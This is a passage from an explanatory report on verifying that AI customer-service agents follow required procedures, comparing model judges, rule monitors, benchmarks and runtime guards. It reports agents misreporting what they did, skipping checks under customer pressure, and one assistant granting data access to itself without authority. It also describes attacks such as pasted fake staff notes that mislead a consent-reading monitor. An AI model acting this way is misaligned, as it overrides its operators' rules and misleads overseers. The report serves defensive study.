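| "end_sessions and notify_owner" becomes "or" | Reset and notice, but no end_sessions |
| The ten-minute limit becomes sixty | Reset eleven minutes after the check |
| The notice must follow the end of the sessions | Valid run with the notice first |

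A test set of a correct run and the table's first four traces would miss the last two errors if every run took only a few minutes and ended with the notice. Adding one trace for each of those errors would catch both. The two faults in the generated retail rule, the missing link between two IDs and the misplaced "or", are also errors that a tester could plant this way.

Some errors deliberately added to a specification don't change its verdict on any trace, so the tester has to identify them by hand. For example, if the specification already requires a valid check in the ten minutes before every reset, deleting a separate rule that the check must come before the reset has no effect.

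None of this finds a requirement that nobody wrote down, because there is no rule to break. The owner of the procedure has to review the specification to find what is missing. Flynt (2026) describes such a review in GroundEval, a program for testing agents that work from company records. The program drafts requirements from what an agent does during a task and rejects drafts with obvious defects, such as a requirement to search an empty list of places. A person then corrects the rest. Flynt warns that a check the agent never made will be missing from the requirements unless the reviewer notices. If the agent skipped notify_owner, for example, the draft for the reset would not require it.

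An owner who can't read formulas can still judge examples. Asking the owner whether to allow a run with two checks followed by two resets, for example, settles what they mean by "one reset per check" faster than showing them two formulas. If the rules translate into finite automata, a program can find the shortest trace that one reading allows and the other forbids.

### Asking a model to judge the trace

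A company could skip the translation, give a model the trace and the procedure in English, and ask whether the run complied. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with logs from agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and measuring a temperature. The truck setting had 27 rules, such as one requiring package 2 to arrive before package 1. They compared four methods, using models ranging from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

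| Method | What the model received | What it had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The log and the rules in English | Which actions broke which rules |
| Judge with examples | The same, plus examples of each rule being kept or broken | The same |
| Judge with examples and facts | The same, plus the true facts at each step | The same |
| Monitor with a model as reader | The text of a step and a list of possible facts | Which facts were true; a program then applied the rules |

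The fourth method had the highest F1 scores in all three settings. Even with a small model reading the steps, the monitor outperformed the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the true facts didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was combining facts across steps.

The comparison favours the monitor in two ways. The researchers defined the right answers as the output of their own monitor when it had perfect facts, so the fourth method could make mistakes only in reading. The monitor also received formulas that people had translated, or that a program had compiled from a planning language, while the judges had to interpret English. But ambiguous English probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate test, the team gave models the same patterns in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula, and no version reliably improved accuracy.

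To find out what makes judging hard, Alamdari and colleagues wrote artificial traces with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Each line was trivial to read. The events were random, so a model couldn't guess that one would follow another, as it might with an invoice and a payment. The simple pattern required event A and, later, event B. The complex pattern was a tree of alternatives with 16 routes through it. Half of the traces satisfied the pattern being checked, so guessing would score 50%.

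| What the researchers increased | Simple pattern | Complex pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps for the simple pattern | Smaller models got worse from about 10 steps and fell close to guessing; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models got worse too, and smaller ones fell to guessing |
| Constraints to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models got worse | The strongest got worse too |
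| Entities described in each step | Smaller models got worse; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest got worse too |

The researchers did not run their monitor on these traces because, given correct facts, it makes no mistakes on such patterns. The monitor is a program, so the number of steps between two events doesn't affect its accuracy.

A typical password reset is at the easy end of these scales, with four rules, usually one account, and a check just before the reset. A strong model would probably judge most such traces correctly. The models the paper lists date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better on the complex pattern as well. A harder trace might come from a long conversation in which the customer asks about several accounts, requests four codes and enters the third. The judge then has to track which address each code went to, which account it was for, and whether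 ten minutes have passed. The artificial traces included no clock times, so they did not test whether a model can apply the ten-minute limit.

### Judges that see only the answer

Flynt argues against using model judges to evaluate agents that answer questions from stored records. Such an agent may give a true answer that it had no valid way of reaching. It might use a document written after the date in question, open a file the user's role does not permit, or say that something never happened without looking where a record would be. GroundEval therefore scores both the answer and the recorded searches against requirements that a program can check. Flynt tested it on an artificial company with 72 people, nine record systems and 22,530 events.

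In the paper's main example, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was asked whether a certain page had been created on 2 March 2026. It answered no. The page existed, but the agent had never opened it. Flynt showed the question and the agent's written answer to two other models. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.9 and praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date, and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. GroundEval gave the answer 0.000 and the searches 0.273, for a combined score of 0.191.

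This example shows the risk of using judges that read only what an agent writes. An agent can claim to have run a search or code check that it never ran, and a judge without the trace can't check the claim. But the example doesn't show that a model would fail if it had the trace, because neither judge received the trace or the right answer, while GroundEval had both. The agent's answer was also wrong, as were its answers in the paper's other two worked examples, so an ordinary answer key would have caught all three without any check of the searches.

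Flynt argues more broadly that a judge can't reliably tell whether a document was off limits on a given date unless it has the access rules, the event log and the timestamps in an exact form. Once someone has supplied those, a program can work out the answer and the judge's opinion adds little. The truck, cooking and temperature experiments support this better than Flynt's own example does, because the judges in those experiments had the whole log, and sometimes the true facts, and still made mistakes.

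GroundEval multiplies its combined score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate of violations over all tool calls. If one call in ten is forbidden, the score drops by only 19%. Like CORE's scores, this score therefore can't replace a pass-or-fail security check.

### Facts that exist only in conversation

The strongest argument for using a model as a judge is that some conditions never appear as tool results. Suppose the helpdesk also requires the customer to agree before the agent resets anything, because the reset will log them out everywhere. One customer agrees by writing "yes, go ahead". Another agrees on a condition, writing "fine, but not until I've saved my work". A third asks a question, "my husband said you'd need to reset it, is that right?" A list of keywords can't reliably tell these replies apart, but a language model usually can.

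Many business rules are like this. Alamdari and colleagues mention a requirement to greet the customer warmly, and Flynt explicitly excludes style and other subjective qualities from GroundEval's scope. A model can also recognise a sensible exception that the rule's writer didn't foresee, such as an identity check by staff.

The retail policy requires explicit confirmation before certain changes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which only records the customer's approval in the trace. A rule can then require a record naming the order before the agent cancels it. But the agent itself calls the tool, so if it mistakes "maybe later" for a yes, it records an approval that the customer never gave, and the rule passes.

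### Letting the model read and the program decide

Alamdari and colleagues' results point to a division of labour in which a model turns text into facts and a program applies the rules to them. For the reset, it would work like this:

1. The tools write their own results to the trace. Whether the code was correct, which account it covered and when the check took place all come from check_code, so no model has to interpret them.
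2. A model other than the agent reads the conversation and answers one narrow question: did the customer agree to a reset of account 4417? It answers yes, no or unclear, and cites the message it relied on.
3. The answer goes into the trace as a fact with a time and an account number.
4. The program applies the order, matching, freshness and follow-up rules, along with a new one that allows a reset only after a "yes" for the same account.

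The model does not have to track how far apart two events were or which of several rules applies. When a verdict is wrong, an investigator can see whether a fact or a rule was wrong, which is much harder with a judge that returns only a score and a paragraph of reasons.

The models still misread some facts. They identified facts with 87% to 99% accuracy in the cooking and temperature settings, but all six scored only 77% to 79% in the truck setting. The monitor still outscored the judges there, presumably because not every wrong fact changes a verdict. But some wrong facts do. If a model read consent correctly 98% of the time and every verdict depended on it, 10,000 resets would produce about 200 wrong verdicts. Alamdari and colleagues' proof that their monitor's final verdicts are correct assumes that the facts contain no errors or omissions.

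An attacker could also cause errors deliberately, since the model reads text that a customer wrote. They could paste in a fake staff note saying that the owner has approved the reset, and the program would treat the resulting fact like any other. Consent can therefore be an extra condition for a reset, but it can't replace the evidence from check_code.

An "unclear" answer should count as no. The agent can then ask again, which delays the customer by a few seconds. Better still, the helpdesk could show a button labeled with the account name and what the reset will do. The click would enter the trace directly, and neither a person nor a model would have to interpret the customer's words.

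## How often do agents follow the required sequence unaided?

Agents often break a procedure's rules when they know them only from written instructions, even if they complete the task. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 120 customer-service tasks. The agents reached the right result in 69% of runs, but reached it by the required process in only 14%. Much of the gap came from errors in what the agents said to customers, such as leaving out a legal notice. Among the runs with the right result, 24% broke at least one rule that a program can check, such as the order of steps.

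Other benchmarks give very different figures because their models, rules and checkers differ. A score is relevant to the reset example only if the benchmark checks the order of the agent's actions as well as the result.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Measuring unaided compliance requires telling the agent the rules and leaving it free to break them. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two copies of each simulated workplace. In one copy, the agent read the rules in English and could ignore them. The other copy had the same tools and database, but it supplied the right answers by using code to check the conditions for every action.

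The five workplaces were a bank, a motor-vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. Each had "service actions", such as renewing a vehicle's registration, and "verification actions", such as looking up its insurance. The conditions for a service action combine in four basic ways, which can also nest:

| Type | Example from the motor-vehicle office | Equivalent for a password reset |
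|---|---|---|
| Single | The vehicle has valid insurance | The customer entered the right code |
| And | The driver is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test | The code was right and went to an address on record |
| Or | The user gives the right password or social security number | The customer passed a code check or an identity check by staff |
| Chain | First verify that the user has a registered vehicle, then that it has insurance | First find the account, then check the code |

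The conditions that held varied across the 663 tasks, so the agent should act in some and refuse in others. GPT-4o wrote a customer request and a database to fit each combination of conditions, at a cost of about 1.4 cents per task.

A run passes only if the agent takes no action whose conditions are false, the final database matches the one from the coded copy, and every service action comes after the checks it depends on. The program tests the last requirement with a directed graph whose arrows link each check to the actions that depend on it.

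The graph detects when an agent skips a required check but gets the right result by luck. Suppose an agent renews a registration without looking up the insurance, and the vehicle happens to be insured. The insurance condition is true and the database ends up correct, so the run meets the first two requirements. It fails the third because the agent never checked the insurance.

In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2%, and Llama 3.1 70B 31.1%. The more expensive reasoning models were tested only on the healthcare tasks, where OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% and GPT-4o 73.8%. These models are now old. Agents also failed if they wrongly refused a valid request, so not every failure was an unauthorised action.

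Some of the difficulty was in finding the relevant rule. Every model the researchers compared except GPT-4o improved considerably when given only the tools and rules that a task needed. A helpdesk that puts all its procedures into one long prompt might therefore get worse compliance than one that supplies only the reset procedure.

Li and colleagues also tested persuasion by having a second copy of GPT-4o play a user who kept pressing for a forbidden action. On healthcare tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 81.7% to 53.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51.2% to 25.6%. Both models started higher than they scored on the full set of healthcare tasks, so this experiment probably used a subset, and the drops might differ on the full set.

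The team renamed the benchmark *SOPBench* (2025) in a June 2025 revision. This version has seven domains, 167 tools and over 900 tests. Of the 18 models tested, o4-mini-high did best, while other powerful models passed 30% to 50% of the tests. Users could still easily talk agents into ignoring the rules. The similarly named *SOP-Bench* (2025) is a separate benchmark, and its most commonly cited scores measure task success.

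### What τ-bench's scoring leaves out

Some τ-bench policy rules concern the order of steps, such as the retail rules on identifying the customer and getting confirmation. But *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) points out that τ-bench scores only the final database and the agent's messages to the customer. An agent that processes a return before the customer agrees can therefore get full marks if the customer did want the return. Yu and colleagues report that τ-bench's creators acknowledge this possibility.

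τ-bench's successors only partly fix the problem. τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also take actions, adds checks on the agent's actions and messages. τ-Voice moves the tasks to spoken conversation but scores only the final database. According to Meyer and colleagues, neither benchmark compares what the agent claims to have done with the record of its tool calls.

Checks for expected calls and messages can also let faulty runs through. *Veritas* (2026) describes tests of a benchmark's official verifier, which can compare databases, look for expected calls and search messages for required information. The tests used deliberate near-misses, such as runs with one step missing or one argument slightly wrong. On 33 tasks, the verifier accepted at least one near-miss and caught an average of 53% of them. This average excludes tasks where the verifier caught every near-miss, so it is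 not the catch rate for the whole benchmark. On another 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks.

Several researchers have re-examined runs scored as successes on the τ family of benchmarks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect τ²-bench scores and found at least one procedural violation in 48. But the violations include doing a sum without the required calculator tool, which is less serious than changing an account without authority.

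In their τ-bench study, Cao and colleagues separate what agents did from what they said. The share of all runs in which the agent's actions obeyed the policy is more relevant to a password reset:

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50% | 36% |

GPT-5 judged all these runs, including its own. The researchers manually checked a random sample of 150 violations it reported and confirmed 89%. Most of the reported violations were therefore real, but the check did not measure how many GPT-5 missed.

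Cao and colleagues found faults in τ-bench too. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry it out. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer, so the benchmark could penalise an agent that had followed the policy.

### A bank agent that must verify its callers

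The task in VAmoS Bench resembles the reset example. Riley, a telephone agent for a fictional bank, can freeze, cancel, activate or replace a credit card. Callers identify themselves with their name, the last four digits of a card, and either the address or the phone number the bank has on file. Riley can open the account to compare the answers, but must not reveal or change anything until they match. If they don't match, Riley must refer the caller to a published phone number.

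Meyer and colleagues tested eleven voice systems on 100 scenarios, three times each, for a total of 3,300 calls. In each call, a simulated caller with a private goal spoke to the agent, which had its own copy of the bank's database. A language model read the conversation and the record of tool calls, and judged whether the agent had met the conditions the researchers had written for that scenario.

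The systems passed 63.1% of calls overall, from 43.0% for the weakest to 71.0% for the strongest. The researchers divided the scenarios into three groups:

| Group | Scenarios | Calls passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: a cooperative caller, usually one verification and at most one change | 30 | 65.8% |
| Complex: for example, several dependent actions, more than one card, or a record that changes during the call | 38 | 52.2% |
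| Adversarial: a caller who puts pressure on the agent over verification, confidentiality, scope, order or its identity | 32 | 73.4% |

The adversarial group had the highest pass rate, probably because the right response is often to refuse, which takes fewer steps than completing a request. But the results within that group varied greatly. Each row below is one scenario, which the eleven systems attempted three times each:

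| What the caller did | Calls passed (of 33) |
|---|---|
| Tried to bypass verification as a branch manager | 33 |
| Applied pressure as a bank employee | 32 |
| Spoke a prompt injection | 32 |
| Claimed to have passed verification already | 29 |
| Tried to find out which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Kept failing verification | 11 |
| Fished for a name or address | 11 |

The agents were good at refusing to act for unverified callers but poor at withholding information from them. For example, telling a caller that the name was right but the address was wrong lets an impostor guess one detail at a time. A rule about the order of steps would not detect this, because the agent changes nothing on the account.

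Agents also skipped a required step under pressure. Riley's procedure requires freezing a lost or stolen active card before replacing it. Agents passed 13 of 33 calls when the caller was impatient and tried to skip the offer of a freeze, but only one when the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze.

The wording of that rule may explain part of the failure. Meyer and colleagues describe it in one place as freezing before replacing and in another as offering a freeze first. If an offer is enough, it is less clear what an agent should do when the caller has already refused. The result still shows that agents tend to give way when a customer objects to a step, but a clearer rule might have improved compliance.

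The 63.1% pass rate also doesn't measure how often the agent followed the whole procedure. Eighty-one scenarios have only one success condition, so an agent could pass while breaking a rule that the condition doesn't cover. Conversely, 57 calls count as failures even though they produced nothing to grade, mostly because they never connected. The researchers had no human-labelled calls to test the judge against.

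The test covered eleven commercial voice products and frameworks, which were not chosen for how capable they were. Six ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that many of the frameworks supported. A bank might well choose such a model because callers won't wait long for an answer, but the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

### Scoring the result and the process separately

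Two other benchmarks turn customer-service procedures into graphs that a program can check. *Beyond IVR* (2026) introduces a score for how closely an agent follows the required sequence of actions. *SAGE* (2026) tested 27 models in six industrial settings and found that they could classify a customer's request correctly but still fail to work out the right next action.

CXBench most clearly separates the result of a run from the process, giving each its own verdict. Its tasks cover banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Its 53 "rule cards" each link a regulatory requirement to the evidence that a trace should contain.

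In one task, a bank customer reports an unauthorised transaction by phone. If the bank requires written confirmation, under US rules it must say so during the call and give the address for sending it. Two agents can file identical disputes even though only one has told the customer about this requirement.

A program checks rules about the order of events, the agent's permissions, and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. GPT-5.6 Sol judges requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises. The process verdict is a pass only if neither finds a violation.

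Of 840 runs, 582 produced the right result, and 116 of those also passed on process. Of the 466 that failed on process, the judge alone rejected 329, the program alone 38, and both 99. The program found a violation in 137 of the 582 successful runs, or 24%.

Agents broke one insurance rule about order in 47 of the 466 runs, even though only 140 runs involved insurance. A rule broken this often may be poorly worded or poorly placed in the instructions. An average over all the rules would hide this, so a company testing its own agent should also report failures for each rule.

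A high success rate did not guarantee compliance. In banking, agents produced the right result in 94.3% of runs but passed both checks in 5.7%. That success rate was the highest of any domain the researchers single out.

The judge does not seem to have been too strict. An expert also reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. The published precision and recall imply that the judge passed 33 of these runs and the expert only 27. However, the team had used these runs to refine the judge, so it could be less accurate on new ones.

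CXBench's agents also had some help. In the standard setup, the agent prepares a draft, and other software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. The agent therefore can't submit something before the customer agrees, which is the mistake most like resetting a password before the check. The 24% covers only the violations that were still possible in this setup.

Yu and colleagues tested gpt-5.4 with direct access to the submission tools. The share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but the original scoring included checks specific to direct submission, and the paper's sample task forbids the agent to submit anything itself. Without those checks, the share was 18.3%, which is not significantly different from 20.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how often gpt-5.4 would skip the confirmation if it could.

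### Four causes of failure

An agent can break a sequence because it forgets a step, uses a wrong argument, gives in to a persuasive user or takes a shortcut to be helpful. A missing check_code call looks the same in a trace whether the agent forgot it or skipped it to help the customer. Testers can sometimes tell the causes apart by changing one feature of the task, such as how insistent the customer is, and seeing whether the failure rate changes.

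Agents forget steps more often in longer procedures. In AgentOrca, the most common error was failing to follow the required routine, and most models did worse as the number of conditions grew. In VAmoS Bench, all eleven systems did worst on the complex scenarios, even though nobody in them was trying to manipulate the agent. Cao and colleagues found that Kimi-K2-Thinking left out about 0.7 expected actions per run, more than twice as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 had its own recurring fault of promising an action after the customer confirmed it and then never making the tool call. In a password reset, for example, the agent might tell the customer that it will notify the owner, then close the case without calling notify_owner.

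The agent may even say it has finished when it has not. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 failures in which the agent's account of its actions or of the bank's records did not match the evidence. One agent told the caller it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered another, but the trace contained only the new order.

**Wrong arguments** are harder to assess from the published scores. AgentOrca recorded few errors in how agents called tools, but a well-formed call can still concern the wrong account. Meyer and colleagues mention changes to the wrong card but don't say how many. In CXBench's standard setup, the software compares the submitted details with the confirmed ones, so agents have fewer chances to make this mistake. These benchmarks therefore provide less evidence about the matching rule than about missing steps.

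**Persuasive users** can be impostors trying to get an agent to take an action they have no right to request. In the AgentOrca experiment, researchers compared agents with and without an insistent user, which isolates this cause fairly well. The insistent user halved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate.

**Helpful shortcuts** happen when the customer seems honest and a rule gets in the way. A caller with a missing card wants a new one, and freezing the old one first looks like a delay. Someone about to board a plane might ask the helpdesk to skip the code, and an agent trying to help might agree. The agent can't verify that the customer is honest without doing the check, so the procedure requires it for everyone.

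### Which failures have newer models reduced?

The best evidence comes from running older and newer models on the same benchmark. The measures in the last column differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another:

| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXBench | gpt-4o-mini: 2.5% | gpt-5.4-mini: 15.0% | Right result and right process |
| CXBench | qwen3.5-plus: 8.3% | qwen3.6-plus: 15.0% | Right result and right process |
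| VAmoS Bench | Gemini 2.5 Native Audio: 64.0% | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live: 62.3% | Calls that met the scenario's conditions |
| SOP-Bench | Claude 4 Opus: 72.4% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 63.3% | Task success |

The comparison between the two small OpenAI models is the most informative. Both reached the right result in about 62% of runs, so gpt-5.4-mini improved on the older model by following the process more often. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: 0.9% to 7.1% for the older model and 9.7% to 22.5% for gpt-5.4-mini. However, about three-quarters of gpt-5.4-mini's successful runs broke a rule. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the older model, because the team had refined the judge using runs by gpt-5.4-mini.

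The improvement between the two Qwen models is less certain because their intervals overlap. The two Gemini models show no clear difference overall. Both passed 84.4% of adversarial calls, but the newer one passed 45.6% of complex calls, compared with 50.9% for the older one. That gap could be noise, since the newer model's overall score varied by nine points between its three sets of calls.

*One Step at a Time* (2026) cites the Claude results as evidence that newer models do not necessarily perform better. However, the results come from two product lines. They also measure whether the agent completed the task, so they provide little evidence about whether it followed the required order.

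Agents have probably improved most at resisting impostors. In early 2025, Li and colleagues tested three models with an insistent user, and all three had much lower pass rates as a result. In mid-2026, voice products passed 126 of 132 calls in the four scenarios where a caller directly tried to get around verification. The tests are too different to measure the improvement.

Evidence of progress is weaker for forgotten steps and helpful shortcuts. The 2026 voice products still failed nearly half of the complex calls and almost always gave in to the caller who refused a freeze. CXBench suggests that newer small models follow procedures better overall, but its main results don't show which of the four causes accounts for the gain.

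None of these results gives a compliance rate for the strongest models of autumn 2026. The newest OpenAI agents in CXBench are gpt-5.4 and its smaller version, while GPT-6 Astra appears only as an alternative judge. A stronger model may forget fewer steps in a long procedure, but it might still skip one when an impatient customer asks.

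## How can a forbidden step be stopped before it takes effect?

An organisation can block a forbidden reset by putting a guard on the agent's calls, or by making reset_password reject any call without proof of a recent code check. Neither method depends on the model following its instructions. But the guard has to receive every call the agent makes, and the proof must be impossible to forge.

### Writing rules for a guard

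AGENT-C, the guard that Kamath and colleagues built, records selected facts about the tools' data alongside each call in the trace. Developers write rules about the calls and these facts in a small language. Two of its five predicates cover most of the reset example:

- before(P, c, Q, d): every call to P that meets condition c needs an earlier call to Q that meets condition d.
- after(P, c, Q, d): every call to P that meets condition c needs a later call to Q that meets condition d.

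One "before" rule expresses the order rule and also requires the check and the reset to concern the same account:

`before(reset_password(account=a), True, f:check_code(account=b), output(f)=="correct" && a==b)`

The label f lets the rule refer to the result of the check, and "True" means that the rule covers every reset.

The freshness rule is harder to write. The language has no clock, and each predicate relates at most two calls, so it cannot directly express "within ten minutes" or "with no other reset in between". Those facts must come from the tools' data. AGENT-C lets developers supply read-only functions, which it runs just before a call. In the retail tests, one function reported whether a refund would go to the order's original payment method. For the reset, a function named `usable_check` could search the verification service's records for a correct code that went to an old address,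 is at most ten minutes old and has not yet led to a reset. The rule would then require `usable_check` to return true for account a.

The follow-up rule becomes two "after" rules, one for end_sessions and one for notify_owner. An "after" rule can't refer to the result of the later call, because that result doesn't exist when AGENT-C checks the earlier call. A call to notify_owner therefore satisfies its rule even if the mail server rejects the message.

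### From a rule to a refusal

AGENT-C translates each rule into first-order logic, which can make statements about all steps or some step of a trace. The order rule becomes:

∀t (reset(a) at t → ∃t′ < t (successful check(a) at t′))

In words, for every step t with a reset of account a, there is an earlier step t′ with a successful check on a. The "after" rules have t′ > t instead. The guard then handles each proposed call as follows:

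1. It checks that the arguments have the right types and runs the functions that read the tools' data.
2. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
3. A solver, a program that determines whether a formula can be true, tests whether the extended trace could still satisfy all the rules, whatever calls come later.
4. If it could, the tool runs. If not, the guard discards the call and the model generates another.
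5. After a set number of failed attempts, the guard adds an error message to the model's context, and the agent continues from there.

Suppose the agent proposes reset_password for account 4417 at 10:02, before the customer has entered a code. No later call can put a successful check before the reset, so the solver finds no way to satisfy the order rule and the guard blocks the call. At 10:05, after the check has succeeded, the guard allows the same call. The agent must still call end_sessions and notify_owner, but it can do so later. Under the four monitoring verdicts, those missing calls are a temporary violation, which the guard allows, whereas a reset before the check would be a permanent one.

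When the model ends the conversation, AGENT-C adds an end marker to the trace and runs the solver once more. If a follow-up call is missing, the run finishes with an error status.

How the model generates a replacement for a refused call depends on how much access the guard has to the model. With an open model, AGENT-C checks each argument's type as the model generates it, then tests the rules once the call is complete. If it refuses the call, it rewinds to just before the tool name and makes the same call less likely, so that the model can produce its next most probable choice. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with a closed model AGENT-C waits for the whole call and, if it refuses the call, sends the entire prompt again.

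Kamath and colleagues compared rewinding with repeated prompts on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Conformance was 100% with both methods. The agent completed more ordinary retail tasks with rewinding (42.1%) than with repeated prompts (36.5%), and it produced fewer tokens (pieces of text) each time it ran, about 359 compared with about 600.

In one retail task, a customer wanted to exchange two kettles and gave an order number. Qwen3-8B first tried to open the order without identifying the customer. AGENT-C blocked this step, and on its next turn the model looked the customer up by name and postcode, then completed the exchange.

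### What the tests found

The main tests used the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, plus 34 hostile tasks that the researchers wrote. Over all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Ordinary customers gave the unguarded models much less trouble than those averages suggest, at least in the retail tasks:

| Ordinary tasks | Model | Conformance without a guard | Completed within the rules, without a guard | Completed within the rules, with AGENT-C |
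|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (115) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail (115) | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline (50) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gains in completed tasks are small, between about one and five tasks in each set, and they don't establish that more customers got what they asked for. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent followed the rules, so a job that an unguarded agent finished by breaking them doesn't count. Some of the gain may come from the guard getting the agent to finish such jobs in a permitted way.

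AGENT-C made the most difference in the hostile tasks, where customers tried, for example, to cancel someone else's order. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 13 of the 17 retail tasks and did what the attacker wanted in five. In one case, Claude tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account when the customer insisted, although its instructions prohibited this. GPT-5 resisted better, and attackers reached their goal in about 4% of its hostile retail runs. With AGENT-C, no attacker succeeded against either model.

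The researchers also compared AGENT-C with two other guards, using open models. In AgentSpec, a rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as rejecting the call. DynaGuard gives the policy in English to a second language model, which judges each step. The results for the largest open model, Qwen3-32B, on ordinary tasks were:

| Guard | Retail: conformance | Retail: completed | Airline: conformance | Airline: completed |
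|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |

DynaGuard let some agents open orders before identifying the customer, yet it blocked so many other calls that agents completed fewer retail tasks than they did without a guard. AgentSpec's results were much closer to AGENT-C's, and agents completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with AGENT-C.

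One of AgentSpec's failures was a breach of the matching rule. An agent running on Qwen3-14B identified a customer correctly, then tried to open someone else's order. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the tools' data, whereas AGENT-C had a function that looked up each order's owner. The comparison therefore reflects both the information each guard had and how it enforced its rules. The team that built AGENT-C also wrote the rules for AgentSpec, and AgentSpec's creators might have written better ones.

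All three guards slowed the agent on ordinary tasks. Qwen3-32B averaged 333 seconds per task without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with AGENT-C and 494 with DynaGuard. AGENT-C needed about 2 GB more graphics memory than the unguarded agent, while DynaGuard needed about 14 GB more because it runs a second model. The delay might be smaller for a helpdesk with six tools and four rules, but customers in a live chat would notice AGENT-C's 44% increase.

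### What the 100% covers

AGENT-C achieves 100% conformance by design. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends without the error status complies with the rules as written. The proof doesn't guard against mistakes in those rules, such as the gift-card gap in their own refund rule.

The proof also assumes that the functions return correct data and that no other process changes the data in the meantime. A busy helpdesk could violate the second assumption. Suppose the agents in two open chats about account 4417 both propose a reset in the same second. Each guard reads the records, finds the same unused check and allows the call, so one check leads to two resets.

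If the run ends with the error status, the proof doesn't apply, and staff have to send any missing notice themselves.

Regeneration can also make a gap in the rules more dangerous. If the rules cover reset_password but not a tool that emails a reset link, a model whose reset has just failed might try emailing a link instead.

The guard cannot control what the agent tells the customer. If a refusal message gives a reason, such as that the code went to a new address, the agent may repeat the reason to an impostor, who then knows what to change. But a message with no reason makes it harder for the agent to help an honest customer. One solution is for the message to name only the next permitted step, such as sending a new code to an address on record.

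### Building the rule into the tool

The other approach gives the agent something to present. When a code is correct, check_code returns a signed proof, and reset_password refuses to run without one. The verification service signs the proof with a secret key that the agent doesn't have, so neither the agent nor the customer can make one up. The reset tool then makes four comparisons:

| Part of the proof | What the tool compares it with | What this prevents |
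|---|---|---|
| Signature | The verification service's public key | A reset with no successful check |
| Account | The account in the reset request | A check on 5120 followed by a reset of 4417 |
| Time of the check | The current time | A reset more than ten minutes later |
| Serial number | A list of proofs already used | A second reset from the same check |

The verification service has to enforce the rest of the matching rule by issuing a proof only when the code went to an address that was on record before the conversation began. Together, these measures would prevent four of the five faulty runs judged earlier. The fifth, a reset without end_sessions, needs a separate remedy.

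If the tool uses one database operation to change the password and mark the serial number as used, two simultaneous chats can't both rely on the same check. The requirement also applies to every caller of the tool, including other agents, engineers' scripts and attackers who have bypassed the chatbot.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product manager, describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had told it to.

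The article's remedy is to give the agent authority for one action on one item. That authority expires if unused, and the receiving system accepts it only once. A separate service holds the power to change access, and the agent never has that service's password or key. The article offers an anecdote and no data, but the same division works for a password reset. The helpdesk agent would have no general permission to change passwords, only a proof for account 4417 that expires at 10:14.

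### Agentic JWT

A token in this context is a signed record that a program presents to show what it may do. (It has nothing to do with the pieces of text that a model produces.) JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs, are a common format. Usually they describe a whole application, and anyone who obtains one can use it until it expires. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes tokens that each cover one agent, one task and one step of a workflow. The process has four stages:

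1. The organisation registers its agents and workflows with an authorisation server. For each agent, the server stores a checksum, a fingerprint computed from the agent's prompt template, tools and settings.
2. A software library running with the agent keeps track of the workflow. When the agent wants to call a service, the library recomputes the checksum and requests a token for that step.
3. The server compares the checksums and confirms that the workflow allows this agent to take this step. It then issues a short-lived token. The paper's sample token lasts five minutes.
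4. The agent signs its request with a private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The service verifies the token and the signature before it acts.

For a password reset, the server would issue a token for the reset step only if the library reported that the code had already been checked. The tool would rely on software running alongside the agent rather than on the service that checked the code. Goswami treats the library as trusted and proposes ways to detect tampering, but a bug in the library's tracking could still allow a premature reset.

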